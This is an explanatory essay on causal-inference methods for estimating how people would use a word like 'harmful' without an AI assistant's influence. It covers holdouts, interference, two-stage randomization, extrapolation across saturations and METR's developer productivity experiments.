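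### Lost cookies, advertisers and a control group that sees ads

All these comparisons require people to stay in their group. Someone who deletes a cookie looks like a new user and may be assigned to the other group. Someone with two devices may be in both groups at once. Suppose people do half of their learning about ads on a phone and half on a laptop, and Google assigns the two devices separately. The laptop is equally likely to get extra ads whichever group the phone is in, so comparing phones detects only half of the learning.

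Sadeghi and colleagues suggest analyzing only the cookies present at the start. That prevents mixing, but people who keep a cookie for months may be unusual, and Dmitriev and colleagues warn that this selection can affect a long test's result more than the treatment does. LinkedIn avoided lost cookies by randomizing member accounts. But its members still saw the normal number of ads on their computers, which would have diluted any learning from the app. In a study of an AI assistant, holdouts could borrow a friend's account or use another chatbot. Participants may also drop out, and the two groups may share training data.

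Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge that randomizing cookies cannot capture how advertisers react. Advertisers hardly notice if Google halves the ads for a small share of users, but if it does so for everyone, they compete for fewer slots and may change their bids and ads, and users will then learn from the new ads. An assistant used by a whole country would similarly change what journalists write and what schools teach. These changes reach both users and holdouts, so comparing the two groups would not measure them, even if they account for most of the assistant's influence.

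Google's control group also sees ads, so the experiments measure what people learn from seeing more or fewer ads than usual. They can't show how someone who had never seen an ad on Google would respond. A developer comparing a new version of an AI assistant with the old one would have the same problem, because both groups would have learned from the old version.

Facebook has gone further, keeping a random 0.5% of its users from seeing any ads since 2013. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes such a holdout as close to an ideal experiment, partly because it lasts long enough for people to adjust. But Facebook's ad-free users still have friends who see the ads and buy the products.

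## Recommender experiments in which both groups train the model

In Google's ad experiments, the system's records of a person's own clicks could distort the result. A recommender system, which selects articles, videos or products for its users, also learns what to show one person from what other people clicked. If a company tests a new recommendation algorithm on half of its users and keeps retraining both algorithms on everyone's clicks, each algorithm learns from the other one's users. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. The same error can arise when researchers estimate uninfluenced usage with a model trained on text from both holdouts and AI users.

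### Why an ordinary test observes neither outcome

Let $z_i$ be 1 if user $i$ gets the new algorithm and 0 if she gets the old one, and let $d_t$ be the training data available on day $t$. Her outcome, such as the number of articles she reads, is $Y_{it}(z_i, d_t)$. The data depend on which algorithm everyone else got, so Brennan and colleagues define the total treatment effect as

$$\tau_{it} = Y_{it}(1,\ d_t(\mathbf{1})) - Y_{it}(0,\ d_t(\mathbf{0})),$$

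where $\mathbf{1}$ means that everyone gets the new algorithm and $\mathbf{0}$ that nobody does.

During the test, some users have the new algorithm and the rest have the old one. If $\mathbf{z}$ is this mixed assignment, the company observes $Y_{it}(1, d_t(\mathbf{z}))$ for the first group and $Y_{it}(0, d_t(\mathbf{z}))$ for the second. In the example of Ana and the AI assistant, one of her two potential outcomes occurs, but here neither term of the formula occurs for any user, so adding users doesn't help.

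The error can be large enough to make the worse algorithm look better. Suppose the old algorithm recommends articles that are already popular, while the new one also tries out recent articles. Without training data from the test, users read 10 articles a week with the old algorithm and 9 with the new one, because some of the recent articles are bad. Training either algorithm on data from users of the old one adds 2 articles a week. Data from users of the new one adds 6, because it covers more articles, and an equal mixture adds 4.

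| | Old algorithm | New algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same algorithm | 12 | 15 | +3 |
| Half have each, with shared data | 14 | 13 | −1 |

The company should switch to the new algorithm, but the test results favor keeping the old one, which benefits from the new one's exploration without showing its own users any bad recent articles.

Both terms of the formula also start from the same data, which the company collected before the test. If an earlier algorithm shaped that data, its influence is in both terms, so the total treatment effect leaves it out.

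### The country experiment

Brennan and colleagues looked for symbiosis bias in an experiment on a large industrial recommender system with millions of users. The experiment randomized whole countries, and the algorithm boosted recently published content only in the treated ones. Both groups' clicks went into the same pool of training data.

If data leaked between the groups, the system would learn from treated countries which recent items people liked and recommend them in control countries with similar tastes. The researchers measured each country's exposure, meaning how much its people had engaged with the same content as people in the treated countries. Control countries with more exposure engaged more with recent content during the experiment, relative to before. In treated countries, the correlation between exposure and this change in engagement was close to zero, perhaps because the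 algorithm there was already collecting plenty of data on recent content.

Brennan and colleagues don't give a number for the size of this effect. They show it only in a graph, rescaled so that the average outcome in treated countries equals 1. The experiment is therefore evidence that leakage occurs, but not that it is large.

They also concede that the before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous. The boost was assigned to countries at random, but a country whose tastes overlap with everyone's will have high exposure under almost any assignment, and such countries may differ in other ways. Countries with similar tastes often share a language, so people may also have passed recent items on to each other directly. Still, shared training data is a plausible explanation, and if it is correct, the control countries do not show what would have happened without the boost.

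### Three ways to keep the data apart

In a data-diverted experiment, each algorithm trains only on data from its own users. This stops the leak, but each algorithm has less data than it would if every user had it. In the example, if half the data brings half the benefit, users read 11 articles with the old algorithm and 12 with the new one. The test correctly shows that the new algorithm is better, but the measured difference is only a third of the true effect.

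The distortion is worse when the groups differ in size, because an algorithm with 1% of the users has very little data to learn from. Companies can avoid this by comparing two small groups of equal size and leaving everyone else out of the analysis. They also have to pay for a separate system for each group. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, point out that a social media company would need to count likes separately for each group and train separate neural networks, often for many experiments at once.

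A user-corpus co-diverted experiment also divides the items, so that treated users see only treated items. Each algorithm then has half the data and half the catalog. If the smaller catalog lowers each algorithm's figure by 2 articles a week, the figures are 9 and 10, and the difference is still +1. If it lowers the new algorithm's figure by 3 instead, the difference disappears.

The third option is to randomize clusters of similar users, such as countries. Neither algorithm loses any data, but some data still leaks between clusters. If 20% of what an algorithm learns about a user comes from outside her cluster, the results in the example are 12.4 and 14.6, a difference of +2.2.

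Clustering does best in this example because I assumed good clusters. Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users and 1,000 items. All three designs reduced the bias, but in their main comparison clustering reduced it least and dividing both users and items reduced it most. The ranking depended on which algorithms they compared and how neatly users' tastes fell into groups. With an ordinary test, the worst estimates of how often users accepted recommendations were nearly ten times the true rate.

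### When shared data still picks the better algorithm

A company may not care about the size of the effect if the test picks the right algorithm. Li and colleagues worked out when a test does so, using bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options while learning how good each one is. Their example is a platform that recommends cleaning companies and learns from customers' ratings.

Suppose one company satisfies 80% of its customers and another satisfies 20%. A greedy algorithm tries each company once and from then on recommends whichever has the better average rating. There is a 4% chance that the good company disappoints its first customer and the bad one satisfies its first. The good company's average is then zero and the bad one's will always be above zero, so the algorithm recommends the bad company forever.

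The greedy algorithm doesn't stay stuck on a worse company if it shares data with an exploring algorithm, which sometimes recommends a company at random. The exploring algorithm keeps sending customers to the good company, so that company's average recovers and the greedy algorithm switches to it. Li and colleagues prove that, with shared data, the greedy algorithm's expected total loss compared with always recommending the best company stays below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive. The exploring algorithm's loss keeps growing because it continues to recommend worse companies some of the time. The test therefore favors the greedy algorithm, although it would do far worse on its own.

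The test correctly shows that an algorithm is worse if it makes the opposite mistake of exploring too much, because such an algorithm keeps doing so whatever data it receives. Li and colleagues prove this for two standard families of algorithms. Their model assumes that all users have the same preferences, so it may not describe a highly personalized system.

They also propose a warning sign for companies that expand a test gradually. If giving the apparent winner to more users worsens the average outcome across all users, the winner may be benefiting from the other algorithm's data. In the article example, raising the old algorithm's share from 50% to 75% lowers the overall average from 13.5 to 12.75 articles, even though its users still read more than the others. But the warning sign can appear late. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, the total loss rose sharply only when the greedy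 algorithm had about 96% of the users.

None of this helps a designer who wants to measure uninfluenced usage. Even if she knows that an assistant makes people more lenient, she can't tell whether they would have called 34 cases harmful or 40 without it. She needs the value of the second term of the total treatment effect, $Y_{it}(0, d_t(\mathbf{0}))$.

### Experiments that the algorithm runs by itself

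A company can estimate some effects without assigning anyone to a group, because recommenders and chatbots already choose their output partly at random. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, treat each of these choices as an experiment on one person. To use this method, the company has to record an output that the person could have received but didn't, and how likely that output was relative to the one the person received.

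Suppose people ask an assistant about phone calls in cloned voices, and some of its answers use a euphemism such as "voice personalization". For each person, the company generates two answers and shows one at random. It keeps only the cases where exactly one of the two contains the euphemism. If $Y$ is 1 when the person later calls such a phone call harmful, the average effect of getting the euphemistic answer is

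$$\mathbb{E}(Y \mid \text{euphemism shown, plain answer not shown}) - \mathbb{E}(Y \mid \text{plain answer shown, euphemism not shown}).$$

Simply comparing people who saw the euphemism with people who didn't would be misleading, since the assistant may use it mostly with people who already like the technology. Recording the second answer solves this problem because everyone in the comparison could have received either kind of answer, and chance decided which. The two groups are therefore alike even in traits that nobody measured.

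When the two kinds of answer are not equally likely, each person's outcome needs a weight based on the probability $P$ of the kind she got. If the company hasn't recorded $P$, it can rerun the model on the same question until that kind of answer has come up, say, five times. If this takes 20 runs, the estimate of $1/P$ is 20/5 = 4. Athey and colleagues show that this estimate is right on average if the company still has the same model version and settings.

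The method measures the effect of euphemistic answers as the assistant writes them, so if they also tend to be friendlier, the estimate includes the effect of the friendliness. More importantly for uninfluenced usage, both answers come from the AI and go to people with the same history of AI influence. The comparison can show that one way of answering makes people more lenient than another, but it identifies none of the three baselines. Identifying the one-answer baseline would require the assistant to sometimes give no answer, which brings back the erasure.

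### A perfect holdout and a contaminated estimate

Suppose an assistant serves 100,000 people, 28% of whom describe a phone call in a cloned voice as harmful. In a holdout group of 1,000 people who have had no contact with the assistant or anyone who uses it, 40% describe it as harmful. If researchers train a model on all 101,000 answers without recording which group each came from, it will estimate the share at 28.1%. The holdout group raises the estimate by only 0.1 percentage points, even though its answers are free of the assistant's influence.

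| Training data | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All 101,000 answers | 28.1% | 0.3 points |
| The 1,000 holdout answers | 40% | 3 points |

The pooled estimate has a margin of error a tenth as large, which makes the mistake easy to miss.

Labelling the holdouts' answers helps, but may not be enough. When a model has little data on one group, it usually relies partly on similar data from other groups. If it gives three quarters of the weight to the holdouts' answers and one quarter to everyone else's, it will estimate 37%. A language model fine-tuned only on holdout answers has a similar weakness if its original training text came from a society that was already using AI. Researchers could start from a model trained on older text, but that text would contain less about recent inventions.

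Pooled text is also hard to correct afterwards. Brennan and colleagues describe one remedy for symbiosis bias, which gives less weight to data that an algorithm would probably not have collected itself. For usage, that would mean giving less weight to sentences that people would probably not have written without AI. But researchers would already have to know how people write without AI to calculate those weights.

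Holdout data therefore has to be stored separately from the start, and the model that estimates uninfluenced usage has to learn from that data alone. The assistant shouldn't train on holdout data, because it might pick up some of the holdouts' stricter usage and pass it on to the people it serves. Comparing the two groups would then understate the influence the assistant would have with no holdouts to learn from.

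A contaminated model has one safe use. Prediction-powered inference, which reduced the number of consultations in the marketplace example, corrects a model's average prediction with human labels. If all those labels come from holdouts, the correction removes the AI's influence from the average. Suppose holdouts would call 40% of a large set of cases harmful and the pooled model predicts 28%. If the model's only errors are the harmful cases it misses, which make up 12% of the set, about 4,100 holdout labels give a margin of error of one percentage point, compared with 9,200 without the model. A real model would make other errors too, so it would save fewer labels. The method also corrects only the average, which isn't enough for a system deciding whether to propose a particular product.

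### What separation costs

Keeping the data apart is of little use if the people mix, so researchers may have to hold out whole towns or countries. Brennan and colleagues estimate that randomizing $C$ clusters instead of $N$ individuals increases the error by a factor of roughly

$$\sqrt{N/C}.$$

For 2,000 people in 40 towns, that is about 7, so a comparison's margin would grow from one point to about seven.

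This rule treats each town as a single person, which is too pessimistic when people in the same town differ a lot. If the correlation between usage rates within a town is 0.05, and each town contributes 50 people, the variance is $1 + 49 \times 0.05 = 3.45$ times as large as with individual randomization. This widens the margin from one point to about two. Restoring the one-point margin requires 3.45 times as many towns, or 138 towns with 6,900 people.

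Surveying more people in the original 40 towns would not be enough. If individual usage rates have a standard deviation of 12 points, as in the withdrawal example, differences between towns produce a margin of 1.7 points even with unlimited participants in every town. A country-level holdout has a worse version of this problem, since there are only about 200 countries and few governments would agree to keep an assistant out for years.

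## A school attendance trial: effects that reach untreated people

Holding out people or even whole towns is of little use if the AI's influence reaches them through others. A trial in the School District of Philadelphia measured how much a treatment can affect people who never received it. During the 2014–2015 school year, researchers mailed five letters to parents of students at risk of missing a lot of school. Most of the letters gave the number of days the child had been absent. Each letter was about one child, so in families with several eligible children the researchers had to pick one. This let them also see what happened to that child's siblings.

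Basse and Feller (2017), in *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference*, examined the 3,876 households with two to seven eligible students, leaving out those that got only a general reminder about attendance. These households had 8,654 eligible students. The researchers had made two random draws:

1. The first draw assigned 2,568 households to get letters and 1,308 to get none.
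2. In each household that got letters, the second draw picked the student the letters would be about.

In the households without letters, 36% of students were chronically absent, meaning they missed at least 18 of about 180 school days. The table compares the other students with the students in these households.

| Student | Chronic absence | Days missed |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the letters | −4 points | −1.2 |
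| Sibling of that student | −3 points | −0.7 |

The siblings got 60 to 80% of the benefit, depending on the measure. Each estimate for chronic absence has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the siblings' estimate is barely distinguishable from zero. The effect on siblings' days missed is clearer, especially after adjusting for traits such as the previous year's absences. The trial did not test why siblings improved. Perhaps parents who had read about one child's absences monitored all their children's attendance more closely.

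If the researchers had sent letters to every household and compared the students the letters were about with their siblings, they would have found a difference of one percentage point and concluded that the letters hardly worked. They would also have estimated the rate of chronic absence without letters at 33%, when the correct figure was 36%. Holdouts who live among users of an AI assistant are in the same position as these siblings.

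### Two-stage randomization and four effects

The Philadelphia trial used two-stage randomization. In this design, researchers first randomly assign each group a saturation, which is the share of its members who get the treatment, and then randomly choose which members get it. In Philadelphia the groups were households. The saturation was zero in households without letters and 50% in treated households with two eligible students, which made up most of the sample.

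Let $\bar Y(1; s)$ be the average outcome of treated people in groups with saturation $s$, $\bar Y(0; s)$ the average for untreated people in those groups, and $\bar Y(s)$ the average for everyone in them. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (VanderWeele, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Halloran, 2014) restates four effects that Hudgens and Halloran defined in 2008. Three of them compare a saturation $s$ with another saturation $r$, which is zero in Philadelphia.

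| Effect | Definition | Who is compared with whom | Chronic absence in Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | $\bar Y(1; s) - \bar Y(0; s)$ | Treated and untreated people at the same saturation | −1 point |
| Indirect | $\bar Y(0; s) - \bar Y(0; r)$ | Untreated people at two saturations | −3 points |
| Total | $\bar Y(1; s) - \bar Y(0; r)$ | Treated people at one saturation and untreated people at the other | −4 points |
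| Overall | $\bar Y(s) - \bar Y(r)$ | Everyone at two saturations | −3.5 points |

The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The overall effect falls between the total and indirect effects here because the letters concerned about half of the students in treated households.

Comparing word usage between an assistant's users and holdouts in the same town gives the direct effect. The holdouts' average, $\bar Y(0; s)$, is the one-person baseline at the town's current saturation. The no-AI baseline is $\bar Y(0; 0)$, which researchers can observe only in a town where the assistant serves nobody.

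The direct effect can mislead in either direction. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in Kenya that gave about $400 to half of the households in randomly chosen villages. Three years later, recipients consumed $235 a month and their untreated neighbors $188, while households in villages without transfers consumed $217. Comparing recipients with their neighbors suggests a gain of $47, but recipients consumed only $18 more than households in villages without transfers, and their neighbors consumed $29 less. Similarly, people held out from an AI assistant could become stricter while its users become more lenient.

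The direct effect can also change with saturation. VanderWeele and colleagues give an illustrative vaccine trial, based on real cholera data, with two groups at 50% saturation and three at 30%. Vaccination prevents 3.6 cases per 1,000 people a year at 30%, but appears to prevent only 1.3 at 50%. The difference shrinks because unvaccinated people at 50% have 2.8 fewer cases per 1,000, since those around them are less likely to infect them, and not because the vaccine works less well. With only five groups, the estimate of this indirect effect is very imprecise. In a real program, the United Kingdom vaccinated about 75% of children and adolescents against one type of meningitis, and cases among the unvaccinated also fell, by 67%, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

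A similar pattern could mislead a company that tracks the gap between users and holdouts. If the gap narrows as the assistant spreads, the assistant may be influencing users less or influencing holdouts more.

Two-stage designs usually assume partial interference, meaning that people affect others in their own group but nobody outside it. Basse and Feller point out that this assumption would fail in Philadelphia if friends from different households skipped school together. They consider it a useful approximation because they expect influence within households to matter far more. The assumption is much harder to defend for a town's use of the word "harmful".

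Researchers also have to decide whether to weight groups or people equally. If people in a town of 100,000 call 60% of the test cases harmful and people in a town of 1,000 call 40% harmful, the average is 50% when towns are weighted equally and 59.8% when people are. A designer who wants to know how people in general use the word needs the 59.8% figure. In Philadelphia the choice made little difference, since most households had the same number of eligible students.

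### Holdouts who absorb the usage around them

To see what this means for uninfluenced usage, suppose that a person's usage rate for "harmful" is

$$U = 0.60 - 0.20\,z - 0.15\,s,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the assistant serves her and 0 if it doesn't, and $s$ is the share of people in her community whom it serves. Without the assistant, people would call 60 of 100 test cases harmful. A person's own conversations with it lower that by 20 cases, and living among people who all use it lowers it by another 15.

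The company serves 99% of the population and randomly keeps 1% as holdouts. The holdouts' usage rate is 0.60 − 0.15 × 0.99, or about 0.45, and the users' is about 0.25. The difference of 0.20 is exactly the direct effect of a person's own exposure. But a designer who took the holdouts' 0.45 as usage without AI would leave out 15 of the 60 cases that people would have called harmful. The assistant has lowered the average usage rate by about 0.35, and the comparison with holdouts measures only 0.20 of that.

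The same data would arise if people would call 45 cases harmful without AI and nobody picked up usage from others. An experiment at a single saturation cannot distinguish the two possibilities, so it does not identify the no-AI baseline.

The difficulty is general. In *Estimating Total Treatment Effect in Randomized Experiments with Unknown Network Structure*, Yu, Airoldi and colleagues (2022) studied estimators that weight each person's outcome based only on whether that person was treated. They proved that, even if people's influences on each other simply add up, no such estimator is right on average unless the design always gives connected people the same treatment. They explain that these estimators cannot easily separate what people would have done anyway from the influence of treated people around them.

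### Extrapolating to zero saturation

Varying saturation across communities lets researchers recover the no-AI baseline without observing a community that lacks the assistant. Suppose the company serves 50% of people in some randomly chosen communities and 90% in others. Under the formula above, the holdouts' usage rate is 0.525 in the first group and 0.465 in the second. The rate falls by 0.06 as saturation rises by 40 percentage points, a slope of −0.15. A straight line through the two points reaches the baseline of 0.60 at zero saturation.

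That works only because the relationship is linear. If the spillover is $0.15\,s^2$, it is weak while few people use the assistant and grows faster as more do. Holdouts then score 0.5625 and 0.4785, and the line through these points gives about 0.67 at $s = 0$. If the spillover is $0.15\sqrt{s}$, a few users spread much of the new usage, and the line gives about 0.54.

| | Spillover $0.15\,s$ | Spillover $0.15\,s^2$ | Spillover $0.15\sqrt{s}$ |
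|---|---|---|---|
| Holdouts at 50% saturation | 0.525 | 0.563 | 0.494 |
| Holdouts at 90% saturation | 0.465 | 0.479 | 0.458 |
| Line extended to zero | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Correct value at zero | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A straight line always fits results from two saturations perfectly, so the researchers couldn't tell from the data whether a straight line was wrong. Adding a third saturation would let them check. With the squared spillover, the line gives 0.63 for communities at 20% saturation, but holdouts there would score 0.59. Using lower saturations also reduces the error in the estimate for zero saturation. For the squared spillover, that error is 0.15 times the product of the two saturations, so communities at 10% and 50% would give an estimate of 0.61. Any estimate for zero still depends on an assumption about what happens below the lowest saturation in the experiment.

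Extrapolation also magnifies chance errors. Extending the line through the scores at 50% and 90% back to zero gives an estimate equal to 2.25 times the first score minus 1.25 times the second. If each score has a margin of error of two percentage points, the estimate at zero has a margin of about five.

The researchers therefore need communities at zero saturation, where they can measure the no-AI baseline instead of inferring it. Earlier field experiments have included such communities. Aronow and colleagues describe a voter turnout study in Chicago that mailed letters to all households in some neighborhoods, half in others, a single household in others and none in the rest. A French study of job placement assistance assigned cities to one of four saturations or to a control condition. It found that job seekers who got no help were less likely to find stable work in cities where others got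 it. The study could not have detected this effect without the control cities.

A mailing and a job program last for months, but an AI assistant may take years to change what people call harmful. A community at zero saturation would have to go without the assistant that whole time, starting before anyone there had used it.

### Words can tip

The three formulas in the table all describe gradual change, but word usage may not change gradually, because it is a convention. People mostly use a word as they expect others to use it, since anyone who doesn't risks being misunderstood. An old usage can therefore persist while only a minority has adopted a new one, then decline quickly once enough people have switched. Yu and colleagues say their model excludes some cases, including influence that appears only after a minimum number of neighbors have the treatment.

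Suppose everyone's usage rate in a town stays at 0.60 until the assistant serves 40% of its people, then drops to 0.45. Holdouts in towns at 50% and 90% saturation would both score 0.45, so a line through them would be flat and give 0.45 at zero saturation. The researchers would wrongly conclude that holdouts pick up nothing from the people around them, because every town in the experiment had already passed the 40% threshold. If the towns were at 30% and 50%, the holdouts would score 0.60 and 0.45, and the line would give 0.83 at zero saturation, well above the true rate of 0.60.

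Tipping may also depend on chance, such as whether the assistant serves the editor of the local newspaper. If half of the towns at 50% saturation have tipped and half have not, their holdouts average 0.525, the same as under the gradual formula, although no town is close to that figure. Researchers can detect this split by looking at each town separately, but the average becomes much less precise. With 20 such towns, chance differences in how many tip would give the average a margin of error of about three percentage points, even if researchers surveyed every holdout.

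Once a town has tipped to a new use of "harmful", it may not return to the old one even if the company withdraws the assistant, because each person would still expect everyone else to use the word in the new way. A withdrawal experiment, in which people go without the assistant but keep talking to a community whose usage has changed, could therefore badly underestimate how long the assistant's influence lasts.

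### Influence that crosses borders

Communities at zero saturation show the no-AI baseline only if AI-influenced usage doesn't reach them from outside, and it can reach them in many ways. People read national newspapers whose reporters use the assistant. Newcomers bring usage from the towns they left, and products come with labels and warnings written with the assistant's help. The spread of chatbot vocabulary into everyday speech suggests such routes matter.

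Suppose people in every town get 40% of what they read and hear from a wider society in which the assistant serves 99% of people. In a town at zero saturation, the usage rate is then

$$0.60 - 0.15 \times 0.40 \times 0.99 \approx 0.54.$$

Extrapolating to zero saturation doesn't reveal the error. Holdouts in towns at 50% and 90% saturation would score about 0.496 and 0.460, and the line through those points also gives 0.54 at zero. The extrapolated value matches the observed one because the outside influence is the same in every town.

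Aronow and colleagues simulated a milder version of the problem with six groups of 75 people, pairing each group with another. People influenced others in their own group and in its paired group, but the analysis assumed that influence stayed within groups. The estimates of the direct, indirect, total and overall effects were all biased, because some groups recorded at the same saturation had a partner at high saturation and others had a partner at low saturation.

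Distance can help when influence is local. Researchers running a set of experiments on campaign lawn signs made sure that no two neighboring voting precincts both got signs. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial in Honduras, randomized villages to different dosages and then chose households within them, assuming that villages did not influence one another. That assumption is plausible for health advice that a visitor gives at home, but less so for a word that people also encounter in national news and on packaging.

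A language border might block influence better than distance does. A company could keep its assistant out of a small country with its own language, where people read less foreign text. But the researchers would be comparing "harmful" with its nearest translation, and the two words may always have covered different cases. They could survey both countries before and after the launch and compare changes instead of levels. With only one or two such countries, though, they could not distinguish the assistant's influence from that of a local scandal or a new law. Translated news would still carry some of the new usage into the country without the assistant, and if the assistant trained on text from that country, influence would also run from there to the countries that had the assistant.

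### When nobody knows who talks to whom

If researchers knew everyone's contacts, they could look within ordinary towns for holdouts whose contacts don't use the assistant. Assigning individuals at random produces very few such holdouts. At 50% saturation, a holdout with ten contacts has about a 1 in 1,000 chance that none of them use the assistant, and at 99% the chance is 1 in $10^{20}$. Assigning clusters of connected people together makes such holdouts more common, but it requires a map of the connections.

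Researchers rarely have that map. Nakashima, Okazaki and Kawano (2026) note in *Outcome-Adaptive Lasso with a Mixed-Effects Model under Partial Interference* that the network is often unknown and hard to identify, and that assuming separate groups is a practical but fairly restrictive workaround. An incomplete map can mislead researchers. If it includes only online friendships, a holdout whose colleagues all use the assistant may look isolated, and her score would lower the estimate of usage without AI. In simulations by Aronow and colleagues, the bias grew with the share of missing connections.

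Some methods don't need a map of the network. *Identification and Estimation of Heterogeneous Interference Effects under Unknown Network* (2025) infers which community each person belongs to and then estimates how much the communities affect one another. *Evaluating Policy Effects under Network Interference without Network Information* (2025) gives a range for the effect instead of a single figure. It notes that one competing method requires researchers to know the average outcome without treatment, and another requires a known measure of distance over which influence fades.

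Hu, Li and Wager (2021), in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, show that a single experiment in which each person gets the treatment by an independent random draw can identify the effect of slightly raising everyone's chance of treatment, including the influence people have on one another. For an assistant that serves 99% of people, this is the effect of moving slightly above or below 99%. With the squared spillover, a designer who used that effect to extrapolate in a straight line to 0% would estimate usage without AI at 0.75 instead of 0.60.

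Another approach, causal message passing, uses changes over time. It estimates how the distribution of outcomes in one period depends on the previous period's outcomes and on how many people get the treatment, then simulates what would have happened with no treatment. *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments* (Tan, Shirani and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two commercial field experiments with about 7,000 and 4,000 participants, and compared it with a method that used records of who had interacted with whom. The two methods agreed on the direction of all six effects, while an analysis that ignored spillover got the opposite direction for four of them.

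This is encouraging but limited evidence for measuring usage. For confidentiality, Tan and colleagues report only the direction and statistical significance of each effect, and nobody knows the true effects. A designer who wants to define "harmful" needs to know whether the no-AI figure is 0.54 or 0.60, and agreement on direction isn't enough to determine that. The method also assumes that influence works in much the same way throughout the experiment, an assumption that fails if a word's usage reaches a tipping point, which is when it matters most.

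Yu and colleagues offer the simplest solution. If the average outcome before the experiment is known and everyone has the same chance $p$ of treatment, they estimate the effect of treating everyone as

$$\frac{1}{p}\left(\text{average now} - \text{average before}\right).$$

In the worked example with the straight-line spillover, serving half of the population lowers the average usage rate from 0.60 to 0.425. Researchers can divide the change of −0.175 by 0.5 to get −0.35, the correct effect of serving everyone, without knowing who talks to whom.

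However, the formula requires the usage rate without the assistant, which is the number a designer interested in uninfluenced usage is trying to find. A survey before the launch could supply it, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when outcomes drift for other reasons. Suppose new safety laws would have lowered the usage rate from 0.60 to 0.56 even without the assistant. The average with half of the population served is then 0.385, and the formula gives −0.43. The formula attributes the 0.04 drop from the laws to the assistant and doubles it by dividing by 0.5. Towns at zero saturation could show how much of the change was drift, if the same laws applied there and the assistant's influence had not reached them.

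## METR's programming experiment: people who decline to work without AI

Withholding an assistant from a whole town can show usage without AI only if the residents are willing to go without AI. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found that many programmers are no longer willing to work without it, so its experiment on programming speed largely lost its control condition.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues paid 16 developers $150 an hour to complete 246 tasks in their own projects. The developers described each task before a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to save time and believed afterwards that it had.

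METR began a second study in August 2025, with newer AI tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they consider them unreliable.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, 10 from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
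| Second study, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

### Which developers and tasks were missing

Some developers declined to join because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. One participant in the first study had already said this was a reason they probably wouldn't return.

Of the developers who did join, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on five of them and 60% on the other five. AI saves 35% of the time over all ten, but if the developer submits only the first five, the experiment will measure a saving of only 10%.

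In both cases the selection comes before the coin flip, so the tasks with and without AI are still comparable. The estimate is correct for the tasks in the study but not for these developers' work in general. Abandoning a task after the coin flip is worse, because it makes the two sets of tasks different. Suppose half of all tasks take one hour and half take five, with or without AI. If developers abandon half of the five-hour tasks whenever they can't use AI, the average time for finished tasks without AI falls from 3 hours to 2.3, and AI appears to make tasks take 29% longer. In the first study, developers failed to finish about as many tasks with AI (six) as without it (seven). In the second, some developers were less likely to finish a task without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

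METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks developers declined mainly because they expected more from AI, and that the lower pay contributed. Since pay and expectations both changed between the two studies, the data can't show how many developers would have stayed for $150 an hour.

METR concludes that its results probably understate the speedup, because the missing developers and tasks are those people expected AI to help most. This assumes that AI helps more where developers expect it to, which is not obvious given how wrong their expectations were in the first study. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found some support for this assumption in METR's data. AI sped up tasks by 12% where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on other tasks. This is weak evidence, because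 TFD chose that cut-off partly for the large difference it gave. TFD roughly estimates that the overall speedup would rise from 6% to 20% if half of the data is missing and would have shown some of the largest gains.

### Studies in which nobody gives up AI

METR is considering six other approaches. It could run shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, or give everyone the same task. It could randomize developers instead of tasks, which would reduce the bias from developers choosing which tasks to include. But more developers would refuse to take part, since some would have to give up AI entirely. The other three approaches are questionnaires, records of how developers use AI, and tests of AI agents working alone.

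METR has since tried several of them. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results. Both groups had AI, so the pilot measures how much one model helps compared with another, much as Google's ad experiments compared people who all saw ads.

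METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR warns that such answers may be too high. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents at least double the output of the company's researchers. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

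These studies replace the missing control condition with an older model, people's guesses or an economic theory. None of these would work well for the word "harmful". A designer could ask people how they would use the word if they had never talked to an AI, but they would have to guess, and AI would already have influenced their guesses.

### Willingness is something AI changes

Suppose a company asks 1,000 randomly chosen people to go without its assistant for two years, and 700 agree. The 700 may be warier of new technology than the rest, and may always have called more things harmful. The rate at which they call things harmful could be free of AI influence and still be a poor estimate of the rate for all 1,000.

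Using AI may also affect who agrees to work without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants GPT-5's help with 12 fraction problems, then removed it without warning. After only about ten minutes with the AI, these participants skipped 20% of the next three problems, compared with 11% for people who had worked alone throughout.

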